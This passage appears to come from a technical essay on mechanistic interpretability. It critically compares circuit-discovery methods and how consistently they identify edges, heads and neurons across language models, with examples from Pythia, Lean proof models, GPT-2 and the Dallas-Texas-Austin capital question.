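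Another of their tests is weaker evidence. They copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, even when the prompts used words of different frequencies. But they report this for the layer where copying worked best, layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so copying it reveals little about how the model found it.

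### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result of evaluating a circuit also depends on which edges the test keeps. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the chosen edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every edge leaving a component if at least one of them was chosen.

In Pythia-1.4B, the shared edges reach about 12% accuracy with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation. Both tests include the same components, so the difference comes from edges that ACDC did not select for this core. Edge-level evaluation shows that the core shared by the model's circuits is missing most of the connections it needs, although source-level evaluation would make it look nearly sufficient.

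The agreement experiments on features and neurons, which ablate only nodes, are similarly permissive. A graph of whole components can also hide differences between the features that one head carries. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test features inside components, so we can't infer from their results how much feature circuits vary. Feature edges could vary more than component edges because of redundancy between features, or less because features separate a head's different signals.

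### Comparing two versions of a model

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used the same method on different models. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One model was dense, and another had 75% of its weights held at zero.

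For each model, Sheng and Fu counted the circuit's connections through each attention head and compared the ten heads with the highest counts. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads. But many heads had equal counts, and the software had broken ties by listing order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, so nearly all of the apparent agreement came from the listing order.

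They also sorted connections into groups by layer, type of component, and role in simpler proofs. The top ten groups in the two models had an overlap of 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap rose to 0.78–0.80, but the random baseline for the sparse model was also high, at 0.75–0.77. The order of the groups agreed more than chance would predict, so the repeated extractions were not simply random.

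In a separate analysis, Sheng and Fu adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights. On all nine tasks, the ten highest-scoring weights in the dense model had no overlap with the ten highest in the sparse model. The random baseline was also zero, as expected when choosing ten weights from hundreds of millions. Two models that perform identical computations could also show no overlap, because reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change what it does. There is little reason to expect the same computation to be in the same place in two separately trained models.

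The weights on these lists affected performance: in 16 of 18 cases, setting the 10,000 highest-scoring weights to zero raised the loss more than removing comparable random weights. Sheng and Fu also describe one proof on which the dense and sparse models carry out the same broad steps with different components. In both, attention selects information from earlier in the prompt and writes it to a later position, where MLPs raise the logits of the correct proof commands. This example shows how the same explanation could apply to both models even if they use different weights, though one proof can't establish that they share a mechanism.

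### Rewording the prompt

A method's results might vary less if it looked for what stays the same when the wording changes. *Beyond Patching* introduces spectral circuit analysis, which does this without counterfactual prompts, but it ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices rather than edges.

The method starts with 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over each example's paraphrases. Then, one layer at a time, it applies singular value decomposition to the gradients of the attention heads or MLP matrices to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size. A head scores highly if it has a large share of those directions relative to its number of parameters, and if the gradients in its part of the layer point in a consistent direction across examples.

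To check that paraphrases give similar gradients, *Beyond Patching* divides the average gradient distance between paraphrases of one example by the average gradient distance between different examples. A lower ratio means that wording affects the gradient less. The ratio is 0.13 for one version of subject–verb agreement, 0.57 for name identification, and 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects, where rewording a question changes the gradient almost as much as asking a different one.

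A second check measures how consistently the five paraphrases agree on the sign of a weight's gradient. The score would average 0.375 if the signs were random, and it is 0.6 when four of the five agree. Averages for the twelve tasks range from 0.54 to 0.76. These results support the assumption behind the method, though more strongly for some tasks than others. But they describe only the gradients that go into the ranking, and two sets of similar gradients can still place different heads above the cutoff.

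In GPT-2 small, the method does about as well as the EAP family or better at finding heads that affect the output. For name identification, its top ten heads all belong to a circuit of 26 heads that researchers had found by hand, and so do EAP-IG's top ten. This is good evidence that both methods find relevant heads, but not that they find the same ones. Two lists of ten from those 26 heads could have none in common, and two chosen at random would share about four.

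*Beyond Patching* also identifies nine attention heads, all in the first three layers, that help with all twelve tasks. General-purpose parts like these can make circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. When two scores agree on such parts, their agreement is weak evidence of how the model solves the particular task.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Two studies of the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas can be compared by their explanations instead of their edges. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues then traced it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using individual MLP neurons.

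They kept each neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined value of the top five logits, which left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues found.

The match is striking for such different units, but part of it comes from how Arora and colleagues chose the neurons. They knew the earlier categories, and the 23 neurons they chose are only 9% of those in the circuit. Broad groups also make agreement easier. If two graphs each join a Dallas neuron to a Texas neuron but use different neurons, they have no edges in common but give the same explanation.

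The interventions are therefore more convincing than the labels. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, and chose one value per group to display. For every group except "state", this changed the model's most likely answer, and the change fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states instead.

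They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most cases, scaling this neuron alone could switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state, such as from *Austin* to *Texas*. This suggests that the neuron helps with the step from a state to its capital. The *circuit-tracer* experiment, which changed the answer to *Sacramento*, had already found an intermediate Texas step in a different model, Gemma-2-2B, so the explanation doesn't depend on a single model or kind of unit.

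None of this shows how the choice of edge score affected the results, because the model, the units and the scoring procedure all changed between the Claude and Llama studies. If the studies had disagreed, any of the three changes could have been the cause. Their agreement doesn't show that the scores rank edges alike either, because a strong Texas step might appear in the graph under almost any reasonable score.

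RelP with a zero baseline is itself activation-weighted, so the two scores were not from opposite families. A comparison that isolated the effect of the score would compute edges with both scores on the same model, dictionary and prompts. It would then compare the overlap between the two graphs with the overlap between graphs that each score produces on different samples of prompts.

To test the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" itself, a researcher would have to suppress the "Dallas" group's input to the "Texas" neurons and check whether those neurons' activations fall by the amount each score predicts.
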